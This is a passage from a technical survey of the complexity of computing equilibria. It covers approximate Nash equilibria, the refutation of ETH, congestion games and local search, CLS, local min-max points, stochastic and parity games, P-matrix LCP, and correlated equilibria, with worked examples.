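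Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos proved upper limits on $\delta$ by showing that, for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$ and $\delta > 1/5$, a polynomial-time algorithm can satisfy all but a $\delta$ fraction of the gates of a generalized circuit to within $\varepsilon$. For Pure-Circuit instances that use each variable once, $\delta > 1/8$ is enough.

The number $1/8$ comes from counting gates. An OR gate has two inputs and one output, PURIFY has one input and two outputs, and NOT has one of each. Every variable is the output of one gate and the input of one gate, so the circuit has equally many OR and PURIFY gates, and at most half of all gates are OR gates. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos prove that we can break every long cycle by ignoring a quarter of the OR gates and a small fraction of the others. The remaining gates form small groups that we can solve one after another by exhaustive search.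 In total, we ignore little more than $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac18$ of the gates.

### Smaller errors and more players

The sampling algorithm runs in time $N^{O(\log N/\varepsilon^2)}$, so halving the error quadruples the exponent. Birthday repetition only shows that the exponent has to grow like $1/\varepsilon$. Two blocks of size $k$ share about $k^2/m$ edges, so the relevant payoffs shrink by that factor and $\varepsilon$ can be at most about $k^2/m$. Since $\log N \approx k$, this gives $m \approx (\log N)^2/\varepsilon$ and a lower bound of about $N^{\log N/\varepsilon}$.

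*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, September 2026) closed the gap with a proof that GPT-5.6 helped to generate. Golowich divides one player's nodes into $t$ large blocks of size $m/t$ and the other's into $m/t$ small blocks of size $t$. A large block and a small block then share about one edge, however large $m$ is.

Listing every combination of actions for a large block would take $2^{m/t}$ actions, which is too many. Golowich instead lets the player choose from about $2^t$ selected patterns. Mixtures of these patterns can still represent every combination of probabilities, but on a scale that is smaller by a factor of about $t/\sqrt m$. The error can therefore be about $t/\sqrt m$, while $\log N$ is about $t$. This gives $m \approx (\log N)^2/\varepsilon^2$ and a lower bound of

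$$N^{(\log N/\varepsilon^2)^{1-c}} \quad \text{for every constant } c > 0.$$

The bound holds when $\varepsilon$ goes to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$. Golowich assumed both PCP-for-PPAD and ETH for PPAD, while OpenAI's theorem requires only ETH for PPAD. If ETH for PPAD holds, no algorithm can improve the exponent of the 2003 algorithm by a fixed power.

Deng and colleagues considered larger errors in October 2026. The error guaranteed by known polynomial-time algorithms approaches 1 as the number of players grows, and it was open whether some fixed error below 1 could be achieved in polynomial time for every number of players. They proved that it cannot if ETH for PPAD is true. Under that assumption, for every constant $\varepsilon < 1$, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium requires quasi-polynomial time, even when all payoffs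 are 0 or 1 and the players have interchangeable roles.

Their reduction starts with a game $G$ in which finding a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium is hard for some small constant $\delta$. In the new game, each of the $C$ players names a sequence of $t$ combinations of actions in $G$. A filter then runs for $t$ rounds. In each round it scores the named combinations by how well their actions do against the average of what everyone named, and lowers the weights of low-scoring sequences until the total weight has fallen to a fixed fraction $q$ of its value at the start of the round. A player earns 1 if the filter never lowered the weight of their sequence, and 0 otherwise. The average payoff is therefore at most $q^t$ whatever the players do, which is close to 0 when $t$ is large.

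Given any strategies for the new game, we can run the same filter on them and check in every round whether the current average gives a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium of $G$. If it never does, poorly scoring combinations have so much weight in each round that the filter only needs to lower their weight. A player who names a combination with the highest score in every round will almost certainly earn 1. Everyone else could do the same, so the average regret is close to 1. This is impossible in an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium with $\varepsilon < 1$ once $t$ and $C$ are large enough, so one of the checks must succeed.

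This reduction increases the number of players, so it does not raise the error for which two-player games are hard. For two players, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for errors just above 0.30954. Assuming ETH for PPAD, Rubinstein's theorem rules out such an algorithm for some small constant error, but it does not specify the constant. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for an error of 1%.

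### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

OpenAI announced the refutation of the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is about satisfiability, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, on October 26, 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with a proof formalized in Lean, followed within a day. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time for formulas with $n$ variables as

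$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Some lower bounds for equilibria had assumed ETH. In 2015 Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein studied the problem of finding an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the highest of any equilibrium. The sampling algorithm also solves this problem, because it changes each player's payoff by at most $\varepsilon/2$. Braverman and colleagues proved that, under ETH, no algorithm is much faster, but this bound is now unsupported. They could use ETH, a hypothesis about satisfiability, because Megiddo's argument doesn't apply to questions about particular equilibria.

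Brunner and colleagues recommend returning instead to the slightly weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time $2^{L^{1-c}}$ on formulas of length $L$, for any constant $c > 0$. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. Brunner and colleagues prove that lower bounds based on reductions from satisfiability usually still hold under this hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

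Braverman and colleagues' reduction turns a formula of size $s$ into a game with about $N = 2^{\sqrt s}$ actions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. By the same reasoning, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out algorithms that find high-payoff equilibria in time $N^{(\log N)^{1-c}}$ for any constant $c > 0$.

ETH for PPAD is a separate hypothesis, but the new algorithms also apply to End-of-Line. We can write the statement "$z$ is an end of a line" as a formula containing a few copies of the two circuits, with a number of variables proportional to the number of gates $s$. A satisfying assignment gives a solution, so the algorithms solve End-of-Line in time $2^{O(s\log\log s/\sqrt{\log s})}$. If ETH for PPAD had required time $2^{cs}$ for some constant $c > 0$, it would now be false.

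The actual hypothesis allows savings of this size, since it permits dividing the exponent by any fixed power of $\log s$, and the new algorithms divide it by about $\sqrt{\log s}/\log\log s$, which is less than $\log s$. The refutation of ETH therefore does not contradict ETH for PPAD, as Deng and colleagues also point out. Rubinstein's bound and those that build on it still stand because their exponents already allow for such factors.

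The savings also have no effect on inputs of realistic size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

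## Pure equilibria and local search, 1973 to 2026

In most games, players who keep switching to better replies may cycle forever. In 1973 Robert Rosenthal described a large family of games in which this can't happen, because a single number falls with every improvement. These games always have a pure equilibrium, and selfish players reach one by switching this way, though it may take them exponentially long.

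### Rosenthal's potential

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route. The delay on each resource depends only on how many players use it. Suppose three drivers want to get from $s$ to $t$.

| Road | Minutes with $k$ cars |
|---|---|
| $s \to u$ | $10k$ |
| $u \to t$ | 40 |
| $s \to v$ | 40 |
| $v \to t$ | $10k$ |
| $u \to v$ | 5 |

They can take the upper route through $u$, the lower route through $v$, or the shortcut from $s$ to $u$ to $v$ to $t$. Rosenthal's potential adds up, for every road $r$, the delays that one car, two cars and so on would have there, up to the current number of cars $n_r$:

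$$\Phi = \sum_r \sum_{k=1}^{n_r} d_r(k).$$

Suppose two drivers start on the upper route and one on the lower. The road $s \to u$ contributes $10 + 20$, $u \to t$ contributes $40 + 40$, and the lower route contributes $40 + 10$, so $\Phi = 160$. The drivers then take turns improving their routes.

| Move | Driver's own time | $\Phi$ | Total time of all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 160 | 170 |
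| Upper to shortcut | 60 → 45 | 145 | 165 |
| Lower to shortcut | 60 → 55 | 140 | 180 |
| Upper to shortcut | 70 → 65 | 135 | 195 |

Each move lowers $\Phi$ by exactly what the driver saves. Leaving a road with $k$ cars removes the term $d_r(k)$, the driver's delay there, and joining a road with $k$ cars adds $d_r(k+1)$, the driver's new delay. Since $\Phi$ falls with every move and there are finitely many combinations of routes, the moves must stop, and they can only stop at a pure equilibrium. Here everyone ends up on the shortcut and needs 65 minutes, while either of the other routes would take 70.

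The potential does not measure how well the drivers are doing. They started with times of 60, 60 and 50 minutes, so three selfish improvements have left all of them worse off.

### How long the improvements take

If all delays are whole numbers, each move lowers $\Phi$ by at least 1, so the players finish soon when the delays are small. But if the delays have a hundred digits, this argument allows more than $10^{99}$ moves.

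Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is in PLS, the class of problems that reduce to local search. Here the search lowers $\Phi$ at each step. In 2004 Alex Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved that the problem is PLS-complete, even for road networks in which drivers may have different origins and destinations.

Finding a pure equilibrium in a general congestion game is at least as hard as a problem about sharing rooms. Each of several people must choose one of two rooms, and each pair $i, j$ has a number $w_{ij}$ for how much they dislike being together. In 1991 Alejandro Schäffer and Yannakakis proved that it is PLS-complete to find a split in which nobody would rather move. To turn this into a congestion game, we create two resources for every pair, one for each room. A person who chooses a room uses that room's resource for every pair they belong to. The resource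 causes no delay if one person uses it and a delay of $w_{ij}$ if both do, so each person's total delay equals the total dislike they face. Fabrikant and colleagues used a similar construction with groups of three.

If improving moves always reached an equilibrium in polynomially many steps, every problem in PLS would have a polynomial-time algorithm, which is believed to be false. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved, without relying on this belief, that some room problems have starting splits from which every sequence of improving moves is exponentially long. Each move in the room problem is also a move in the congestion game, so the same is true there.

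Fabrikant and colleagues also found an important case in which an equilibrium is easy to compute. If all drivers share the same origin and destination, we can replace each road by parallel lanes that hold one car each and have delays $d_r(1), d_r(2), d_r(3), \ldots$. In the example, $s \to u$ becomes three lanes with delays 10, 20 and 30. If delays never fall as traffic grows, filling a road's lanes in order gives the smallest total delay for a given number of cars, and this total is the road's share of $\Phi$. Minimizing the total over all roads while sending every car from $s$ to $t$ is a minimum-cost flow problem, which has long had polynomial-time algorithms. The solution has the lowest possible $\Phi$, 135 in the example, so it is an equilibrium.

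A planner with a computer can therefore find an equilibrium quickly, but the drivers may not. Heiner Ackermann, Heiko Röglin and Berthold Vöcking showed that even when all drivers share an origin and destination, every sequence of improving moves can be exponentially long. The drivers always reach an equilibrium quickly if each chooses one of $m$ parallel roads. With $n$ drivers there are $nm$ possible delays, and only comparisons between them matter here, so we can replace each delay by its rank. The potential is then at most $n^2m$ and falls by at least 1 with every move.

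Players who ignore small gains also finish quickly. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, changing one player's action changes the potential by at most 1, so the potential varies by at most $n$. Players who move only when they gain more than $\varepsilon$ therefore stop after fewer than $n/\varepsilon$ moves, at a pure $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium. With a hundred players and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is fewer than 10,000 moves. However, a gain that is small compared with the worst delay in the game may be large for a driver whose own trip is short. Alexander Skopalik and Vöcking proved in 2008 that, for any fixed factor, however large, it is PLS-complete to find a state in which no player can cut their own delay by more than that factor.

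Relaxing the demands on every player equally doesn't help in general, but excusing some players does. Ahunbay and colleagues found an exact threshold for games whose payoffs are computed by circuits. They require a fraction $\alpha$ of the players to choose from the best fraction $\beta$ of their actions. If $\alpha \le \beta$, random choices are enough, because a player who picks uniformly at random gets one of the best $\beta$ with probability at least $\beta$, whatever the others do. If $\alpha > \beta$, the problem is NP-hard. For example, when each player has ten actions, it is easy to find choices in which 90% of players avoid their worst action, but NP-hard to find choices in which 91% do.

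### Continuous local search

A mixed equilibrium of a congestion game may be easier to find than a pure one. Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed equilibrium, so the problem of finding a mixed equilibrium is in PLS, as the problem of finding a pure one is. It is also in PPAD, because approximate mixed equilibria are approximate Brouwer fixed points.

In 2011 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined a class for problems of this kind, called CLS for "continuous local search". The input consists of circuits for two functions on a cube, with bounds on how fast they change. One of them, $p$, gives every point a cost between 0 and 1, and the other, $g$, maps the cube to itself and proposes an improvement. The task is to find a point $x$ at which the improvement is at most $\varepsilon$:

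$$p(g(x)) \ge p(x) - \varepsilon.$$

We can prove in two ways that such a point exists. If we start anywhere and keep applying $g$, at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps can lower the cost by more than $\varepsilon$, so we eventually reach one. This walk can be exponentially long, since $\varepsilon$ can be exponentially small. Alternatively, Brouwer's theorem gives a point with $g(x) = x$, where the cost doesn't change. The first proof places CLS in PLS, and the second places it in PPAD.

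The intersection of PPAD and PLS already had a complete problem, but a very artificial one: given an End-of-Line graph and an unrelated local search problem, solve either of them. A problem in both classes reduces to this one because we can translate it into an instance of each kind, and a solution to either gives us an answer. CLS looked like a smaller and more natural class, because its cost and its improvement map belong to the same space. It was therefore a surprise when Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved in 2021 that

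$$\text{CLS} = \text{PPAD} \cap \text{PLS}.$$

Fearnley and colleagues studied gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which a function falls fastest. A stationary point is one where no small step within the domain lowers the function, to a first approximation. Finding a stationary point is in CLS, with the function itself as $p$ and a gradient step as $g$. They proved that this problem is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, even for functions on a square.

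Their proof takes an End-of-Line graph and an unrelated local search problem and constructs a landscape on the square in which every stationary point gives a solution to one or the other. The lines of the graph become paths through the landscape. A height that fell steadily from the beginning of a line to its end would avoid stationary points in the middle, but the circuit that computes the height at a point can't compute how far along the line that point is.

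Fearnley and colleagues instead let the height depend on the position in the square, so a line runs downhill on some stretches and uphill on others. Where a downhill stretch meets an uphill one, there would be a stationary point that does not correspond to the end of a line. They insert a small maze at every such place that encodes the local search problem, so any stationary point there reveals a solution to that problem.

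In the same year, Babichenko and Rubinstein used this theorem to show that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game to exponential precision is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. The connection is that the equilibria are exactly the stationary points of the expected potential. For example, suppose two drivers choose between two roads, each with a delay equal to its number of cars. The potential is 3 if they choose the same road and 2 otherwise. If they take the left road with probabilities $x$ and $y$, its expected value is

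$$2 + xy + (1-x)(1-y).$$

At $x = y = 1/2$ neither driver can lower the potential alone, so this point is a mixed equilibrium. The potential falls if one driver shifts towards the left road while the other shifts towards the right, so the point isn't a local minimum. Improving moves would soon leave it, but it is a valid answer if mixed equilibria count. Nobody has proved that PLS is larger than CLS, but if it is, allowing mixed equilibria makes congestion games easier to solve.

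### Local min-max points

Gradient descent is slow only when we need extreme precision. If the function lies between 0 and 1 and $L$ bounds how fast its gradient changes, a well-chosen step lowers the function by at least $\varepsilon^2/(2L)$ wherever the gradient is longer than $\varepsilon$. On an unbounded domain, gradient descent therefore reaches an approximate stationary point within $2L/\varepsilon^2$ steps, and a similar bound holds on a cube.

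This changes when one player chooses $x$ to raise $f(x,y)$ and another chooses $y$ to lower it. A local min-max point is a pair $(x,y)$ at which, to first order, neither player can gain by a small step. Two-player zero-sum games are the special case $f(x,y) = x^TAy$, which linear programming solves. But even for $f(x,y) = (x - \tfrac12)(y - \tfrac12)$, if both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, each round multiplies the distance from $(x,y)$ to the solution $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. The pair spirals outwards until it reaches the boundary, and no potential function measures the players' progress.

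In 2021 Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved that finding a local min-max point is PPAD-complete when $\varepsilon$ shrinks only polynomially. Their proof needed a joint constraint that kept each player's choice close to the other's. Most games have no such constraint. The case in which each player chooses freely from a cube remained open until February 2026, when Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that it is also PPAD-hard. Unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, no algorithm finds local min-max points in time polynomial in the dimension and $1/\varepsilon$.

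Many hardness proofs for equilibria make one player imitate the other. This fails when the players have opposed interests, because if one gains from being close, the other gains from moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead encode each variable of a Pure-Circuit instance in the distance between the players' strategies, $x$ and $y$, with far apart meaning 1 and close together meaning 0.

A variable also affects the gates that read it, which gives both players unwanted incentives of unknown strength $\Delta$. Bernasconi and Castiglioni make many copies of each variable and add a term $M_i(x_i - y_i)^2$ to copy $i$, with the $M_i$ spread evenly over a range. In a few copies, $M_i$ nearly cancels $\Delta$, so the gate determines what happens. In the other copies, the combined term pushes $x_i$ and $y_i$ in the same direction until they are close together, so those copies contribute little.

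One kind of false solution remains, in which $x$ and $y$ stay together although the gate requires them to be apart. By Brouwer's theorem, no choice of payoffs can eliminate all of these solutions. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore make them hard to find, by choosing payoffs for which any such solution also solves another PPAD-hard problem. They note that Fearnley and colleagues used a similar trick to hide unwanted stationary points in a PLS-hard problem.

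### Problems with a single solution

Some problems in CLS have only one solution for every input. In 2020 Fearnley, Spencer Gordon, Ruta Mehta and Savani defined a class for them, UEOPL, short for "unique end of potential line". Its complete problem is End-of-Line with an added circuit $V$ that gives each string a number. The numbers should rise along every line, and there should be only one line.

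Nobody can check these conditions quickly, so the solver may also return evidence that one of them fails. One kind of evidence is a string $z$ whose successor doesn't have a higher number. Another is a pair of strings $z$ and $z'$, both on lines, with

$$V(z) < V(z') < V(S(z)).$$

If there were only one line and $V$ rose along it, no string on it could have a value of $V$ between those of $z$ and its successor. Mika Göös and colleagues proved in 2022 that the problem is complete for CLS if more than one line is allowed. Their work also gave a simpler proof that CLS equals PPAD ∩ PLS.

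The linear complementarity problem (LCP) for P-matrices, the subject of Megiddo's 1988 note, fits this description. The proof that a solution exists uses a straight walk through cones. This walk gives the line, and the distance walked gives $V$. Each cone the walk crosses has its own stretch of the walk, so there is only one line. P-matrix LCP is therefore in UEOPL, as *Newton Steps are Faster for Linear Complementarity Problems* (Ma, Végh and Vladu, 2026) explains in its survey of earlier results.

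### Stochastic, mean-payoff and parity games

Several games in which two opponents move a token around a graph reduce to P-matrix LCP. Anne Condon introduced simple stochastic games, in which a player called Max chooses the next move at some positions, a player called Min chooses at others, and chance decides at the rest. Max wants the token to reach a winning position, and Min wants to prevent it.

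For example, let Max own position $a$ and Min own position $b$. At $a$, Max can pass the token to $b$, or toss a fair coin that wins the game on heads and passes the token on tails. At $b$, Min can pass it back to $a$, or toss a coin that ends the game in Min's favour on heads and passes the token on tails. Max's chances of winning from the two positions satisfy

$$v_a = \max\left(v_b,\ \tfrac{1+v_b}{2}\right), \qquad v_b = \min\left(v_a,\ \tfrac{v_a}{2}\right).$$

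Both players should toss the coin, which gives $v_a = 2/3$ and $v_b = 1/3$.

To turn this into an LCP, let $w_a$ and $z_a$ be the amounts by which $v_a$ exceeds the values of Max's two options. Neither is negative, and one is zero because $v_a$ equals the better option. For Min, $w_b$ and $z_b$ are the amounts by which $v_b$ falls short of each option. Eliminating the values $v$ leaves linear equations relating $w$ and $z$. If every move has a small chance of ending the game, the matrix in these equations is a P-matrix.

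In a mean-payoff game, two players, Max and Min, move a token forever along the edges of a weighted directed graph. Max wants a high long-run average weight and Min a low one. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, recall that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the token's current position. When both use such strategies, the token ends up going round one cycle, whose average weight is the outcome. If we fix one player's strategy, we can find the other's best reply in polynomial time by finding the reachable cycle with the best average for that player. An optimal strategy for Max therefore proves a lower bound on the value, and one for Min proves an upper bound, so deciding whether the value exceeds a threshold is in NP ∩ coNP.

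Dorfman and Zwick proved that finding optimal strategies for a mean-payoff game from its values is as hard as solving mean-payoff games from scratch, up to polynomial factors. This is true even if we also know an optimal strategy for one of the players.

In a parity game, every position has a whole number, and Max wins if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. We can turn a parity game with $n$ positions into a mean-payoff game by giving each move from a position with number $k$ the weight $(-n)^k$. With ten positions, for example, a 3 on the cycle contributes $-1000$ and even nine 2s contribute only $+900$, so the largest number decides the sign of the average.

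Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games in 2017, which Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024) lists among the best results of the decade. Their method did not extend to mean-payoff or stochastic games. As late as July 2026, the fastest algorithm for those whose running time didn't depend on the size of the numbers was a randomized one, for which Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, improved the bound. With $n$ positions and $m$ possible moves, it is

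$$e^{O(\sqrt{n\log(m/n)})}.$$

Quasi-polynomial algorithms for all of these games appeared in October 2026 from two sources. OpenAI's release of October 6 included deterministic algorithms for mean-payoff games with and without chance, and for games that combine a mean payoff with a parity condition. Soleymani and Farina (2026) solved a more general problem in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*. OpenAI's algorithms use the fact that raising the value of one position never lowers the value of another, which Soleymani and Farina's algorithm does not need.

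They consider any map $f$ from a $d$-dimensional cube to itself that brings points closer together. If the largest difference between the coordinates of two points is $D$, then after applying $f$ it is at most $(1-\gamma)D$. Such a map has exactly one fixed point. The two equations for $v_a$ and $v_b$ define a map of this kind with $\gamma = 1/2$, and applying it ten times from $(0,0)$ gives both values to within 0.001. In general, though, we have to add a tiny chance of stopping to make the map a contraction. To leave the answer essentially unchanged, this chance may have to be exponentially small, and repeated application then takes exponentially many rounds. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm finds a point within $\varepsilon$ of the fixed point using at most

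$$\left(\log\frac{1}{\gamma\varepsilon}\right)^{C\log^2 d}$$

operations and evaluations of $f$, for some constant $C$.

The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point. In each round, it takes every pair of opposite faces and moves one of the two inward by an eighth of the side length. This can cut off the fixed point only if it lies close to the face that moves, so the algorithm only has to identify which face to avoid when the fixed point is near one. To do this, it divides the coordinates into two halves and solves a smaller problem for each half, with the other coordinates held at the centre of the box. This is reliable only when the fixed point is extremely close to a face, so the algorithm repeats the procedure on different boxes and takes a majority vote, which works at the much larger distances required. Each level of the recursion halves the number of coordinates, so there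 are only about $\log d$ levels.

The polynomial-time algorithm on Kalai's list followed within weeks. It solves zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which include simple stochastic games. Mean-payoff and parity games reduce to simple stochastic games, so all three are now in P. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm still covers more games, since it also approximates the values of Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games of 1953, in which both players choose their actions simultaneously.

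### Where P-matrix LCP stands

The new algorithms do not solve P-matrix LCP. The reductions turn games into P-matrix LCPs, and a fast method for the matrices that come from games need not work for others. But the algorithms do remove one reason to think that P-matrix LCP is hard. For instance, *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (2026) reduces P-matrix LCP to an equilibrium problem in games with short descriptions. In September, the paper could add that a fast algorithm for this equilibrium problem would also solve simple stochastic games, but that is no longer evidence that the problem is hard.

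Ma and colleagues reported in November 2026 that P-matrix LCP still had no known polynomial-time algorithm. The best-developed approach is an interior-point method, which keeps the variables positive and gradually shrinks the products $w_iz_i$ to zero. It runs in polynomial time if $x^TMx \ge 0$ for every vector $x$. For other P-matrices, the running time depends on how badly this condition fails, which the *handicap number* $\kappa$ measures. It is the smallest number such that multiplying the positive terms in the sum $x^TMx = \sum_i x_i(Mx)_i$ by $1 + 4\kappa$ makes the sum nonnegative for every $x$.

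For example, the P-matrix

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \alpha \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

with $\alpha > 2$ and $x = (1, -t)$ gives the terms $1 - \alpha t$ and $t^2$. The ratio $(\alpha t - 1)/t^2$ is largest at $t = 2/\alpha$, so $1 + 4\kappa = \alpha^2/4$. If $\alpha = 1000$, then $\kappa$ is about 62,500, and each further digit of $\alpha$ makes it about a hundred times larger. The handicap number can therefore be exponential in the length of the input.

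We can sometimes avoid this by multiplying the rows by positive numbers, which doesn't essentially change the problem. For the matrix above, a suitable scaling reduces $\kappa$ to zero. In *Handicap reduction for linear complementarity problems*, E.-Nagy and Végh (2026) gave an algorithm whose running time depends on the smallest handicap number that scaling can achieve. But they found three-row matrices with an entry $\alpha$ for which every scaling leaves a handicap number of at least $(\alpha - 3)/8$.

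Since 1991, the known bounds on the running time of interior-point methods had been proportional to $1+\kappa$. Ma and colleagues reduced the dependence to $\sqrt{1+\kappa}$ by analysing the standard method more carefully. With $n$ variables, the number of steps needed to shrink the remaining error by a constant factor is at most proportional to $(1+\kappa)\,n^{1/2}$ or $(1+\kappa)^{1/2}\,n^{9/8}$, whichever is smaller. This is still exponential when $\kappa$ is. E.-Nagy and Végh proved that $\kappa$ is at most $2^{O(nL)}$ for a matrix that takes $L$ bits to write down, so a bound with a power of $\log(2+\kappa)$ in place of $\sqrt{1+\kappa}$ would show that the method solves P-matrix LCP in polynomial time.

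## Correlated equilibria and learning, 1974 to 2026

In a Nash equilibrium, players who randomize do so independently. In 1974, Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibria, in which players can act on a shared random signal. These are much easier to find, because for a game given as a payoff table the problem becomes a linear program. Players can also reach a correlated equilibrium by adjusting to past play, without knowing each other's payoffs.

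### A game of chicken

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates the idea with the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards a crossing, and each can stop or go.

| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver goes and the other stops. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver stops with probability $2/3$. Stopping then earns $6 \cdot \tfrac23 + 2 \cdot \tfrac13 = 14/3$, and so does going. The drivers crash with probability $1/9$.

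Suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells without a crash, each with probability $1/3$, and privately tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to go knows that the other will stop, so obeying earns 7 and stopping would earn 6. A driver told to stop knows that the other is equally likely to stop or go, so obeying earns 4 on average and going would earn 3.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each earns 5 on average.

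A distribution over joint actions with this property is a correlated equilibrium. Write $p_{SG}$ for the probability that the row driver stops and the column driver goes, and similarly for the other cells. When the row driver is told to stop, obeying is best if $6p_{SS} + 2p_{SG} \ge 7p_{SS}$. The four conditions simplify to

$$2p_{SG} \ge p_{SS}, \qquad 2p_{GS} \ge p_{SS}, \qquad p_{GS} \ge 2p_{GG}, \qquad p_{SG} \ge 2p_{GG}.$$

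These are linear, so we can look for the best correlated equilibrium by linear programming. Here we can also do it by hand. Adding the first two conditions gives $p_{SS} \le p_{SG} + p_{GS}$, so $p_{SS}$ is at most $1/2$. The drivers' total payoff is

$$12p_{SS} + 9(p_{SG} + p_{GS}) \le 9 + 3p_{SS} \le 10.5.$$

We reach this limit with $p_{SS} = 1/2$ and $p_{SG} = p_{GS} = 1/4$, which gives each driver 5.25, for a total of 10.5. The three Nash equilibria have total payoffs of 9, 9 and $28/3$, so no mixture of them does as well.

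Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and so is every mixture of Nash equilibria. For example, the two friends who want to spend the evening together can toss a coin to choose the place. Each then gets 1.5 on average, compared with $2/3$ in their mixed equilibrium.

The drivers don't need a mediator if they can observe different parts of the same random event. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, describe the device in Aumann's 1974 paper. It has three equally likely outcomes, A, B and C. One driver learns only whether A occurred, and the other only whether C did. If each driver goes when their letter occurs and stops otherwise, the result is the equilibrium that pays 5.

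Aumann later gave a reason to expect correlated equilibria in general. He assumed that the players start with the same beliefs about everything that might happen, including what each of them will do, and then receive private information. If it is common knowledge that everyone maximizes their expected payoff given that information, their actions form a correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray report an experiment by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich in which people playing a game of chicken followed about 75% of recommendations when these formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% when they did not.

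### Committing in advance

Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed a weaker condition in 1978. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player decides whether to obey before hearing the recommendation. Forges and Ray explain it with Moulin and Vial's example:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

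Suppose the mediator picks one of the three cells on the diagonal, each with probability $1/3$. A player who commits to obeying gets 4 on average. If the row player instead chooses a row in advance, she gets an average of $8/3$ from Top or Centre and 1 from Bottom. The column player faces the same comparison, so both are willing to commit.

It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a row player told to play Bottom would infer that the column player will choose Right, and would switch to Top. The only correlated equilibrium of this game is (Top, Left), where each player's payoff is 3, because Top always beats Bottom, and once Bottom is eliminated, Left beats Middle, and so on. The two concepts coincide when each player has two actions.

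### Ellipsoid against hope

The linear program for correlated equilibrium has one variable for every combination of actions. If the input is a full payoff table, the number of variables is no larger than the input, so we can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, including one that maximizes any given weighted sum of payoffs. But if a game has a short description, the program can be far larger than the input. With fifty players who have two actions each, it has about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ variables, though only 100 incentive constraints, two for each player.

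Papadimitriou and Roughgarden used this imbalance in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (2008). They drop the condition that the probabilities sum to one and maximize the sum instead. Rescaling any nonzero solution gives a correlated equilibrium. By duality, such a solution exists exactly when the dual program has no feasible solution. In our example, the dual has only 100 variables but a constraint for every combination of actions.

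We can think of the dual variable $y^p_{ij}$ as the rate at which player $p$ switches from action $i$ to action $j$. The dual's constraints require that, at every combination of actions $s$, the switches raise the players' payoffs by at least 1 in total:

$$\sum_p \sum_j y^p_{s_p j}\,\bigl[u_p(j, s_{-p}) - u_p(s)\bigr] \ge 1.$$

Here $u_p(j, s_{-p})$ is what player $p$ gets by switching to $j$ while the others stay put.

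No switching rates can achieve this. Suppose each player chooses an action at random, independently of the others, with probabilities that the player's own switching leaves unchanged. For example, if a driver switches from Stop to Go at rate 1 and back at rate 2, the probability of Stop is $2/3$ and that of Go is $1/3$. Since switching doesn't change the probabilities, it doesn't change expected payoffs. The average of the left side is therefore zero, so it can't be at least 1 everywhere. This proves, without Nash's theorem or Brouwer's, that every game has a correlated equilibrium.

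Papadimitriou and Roughgarden get an algorithm by running the ellipsoid method on the dual. This method keeps an ellipsoid that contains any solution there might be, and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method cuts off the part of the ellipsoid on the wrong side and encloses the rest in a smaller one. It needs only a routine that finds a violated constraint, not a list of them all. The argument about switching supplies that routine, because for any centre $y$ it gives a product distribution (one in which the players randomize independently) such that $y$ violates the average of the constraints over that distribution.

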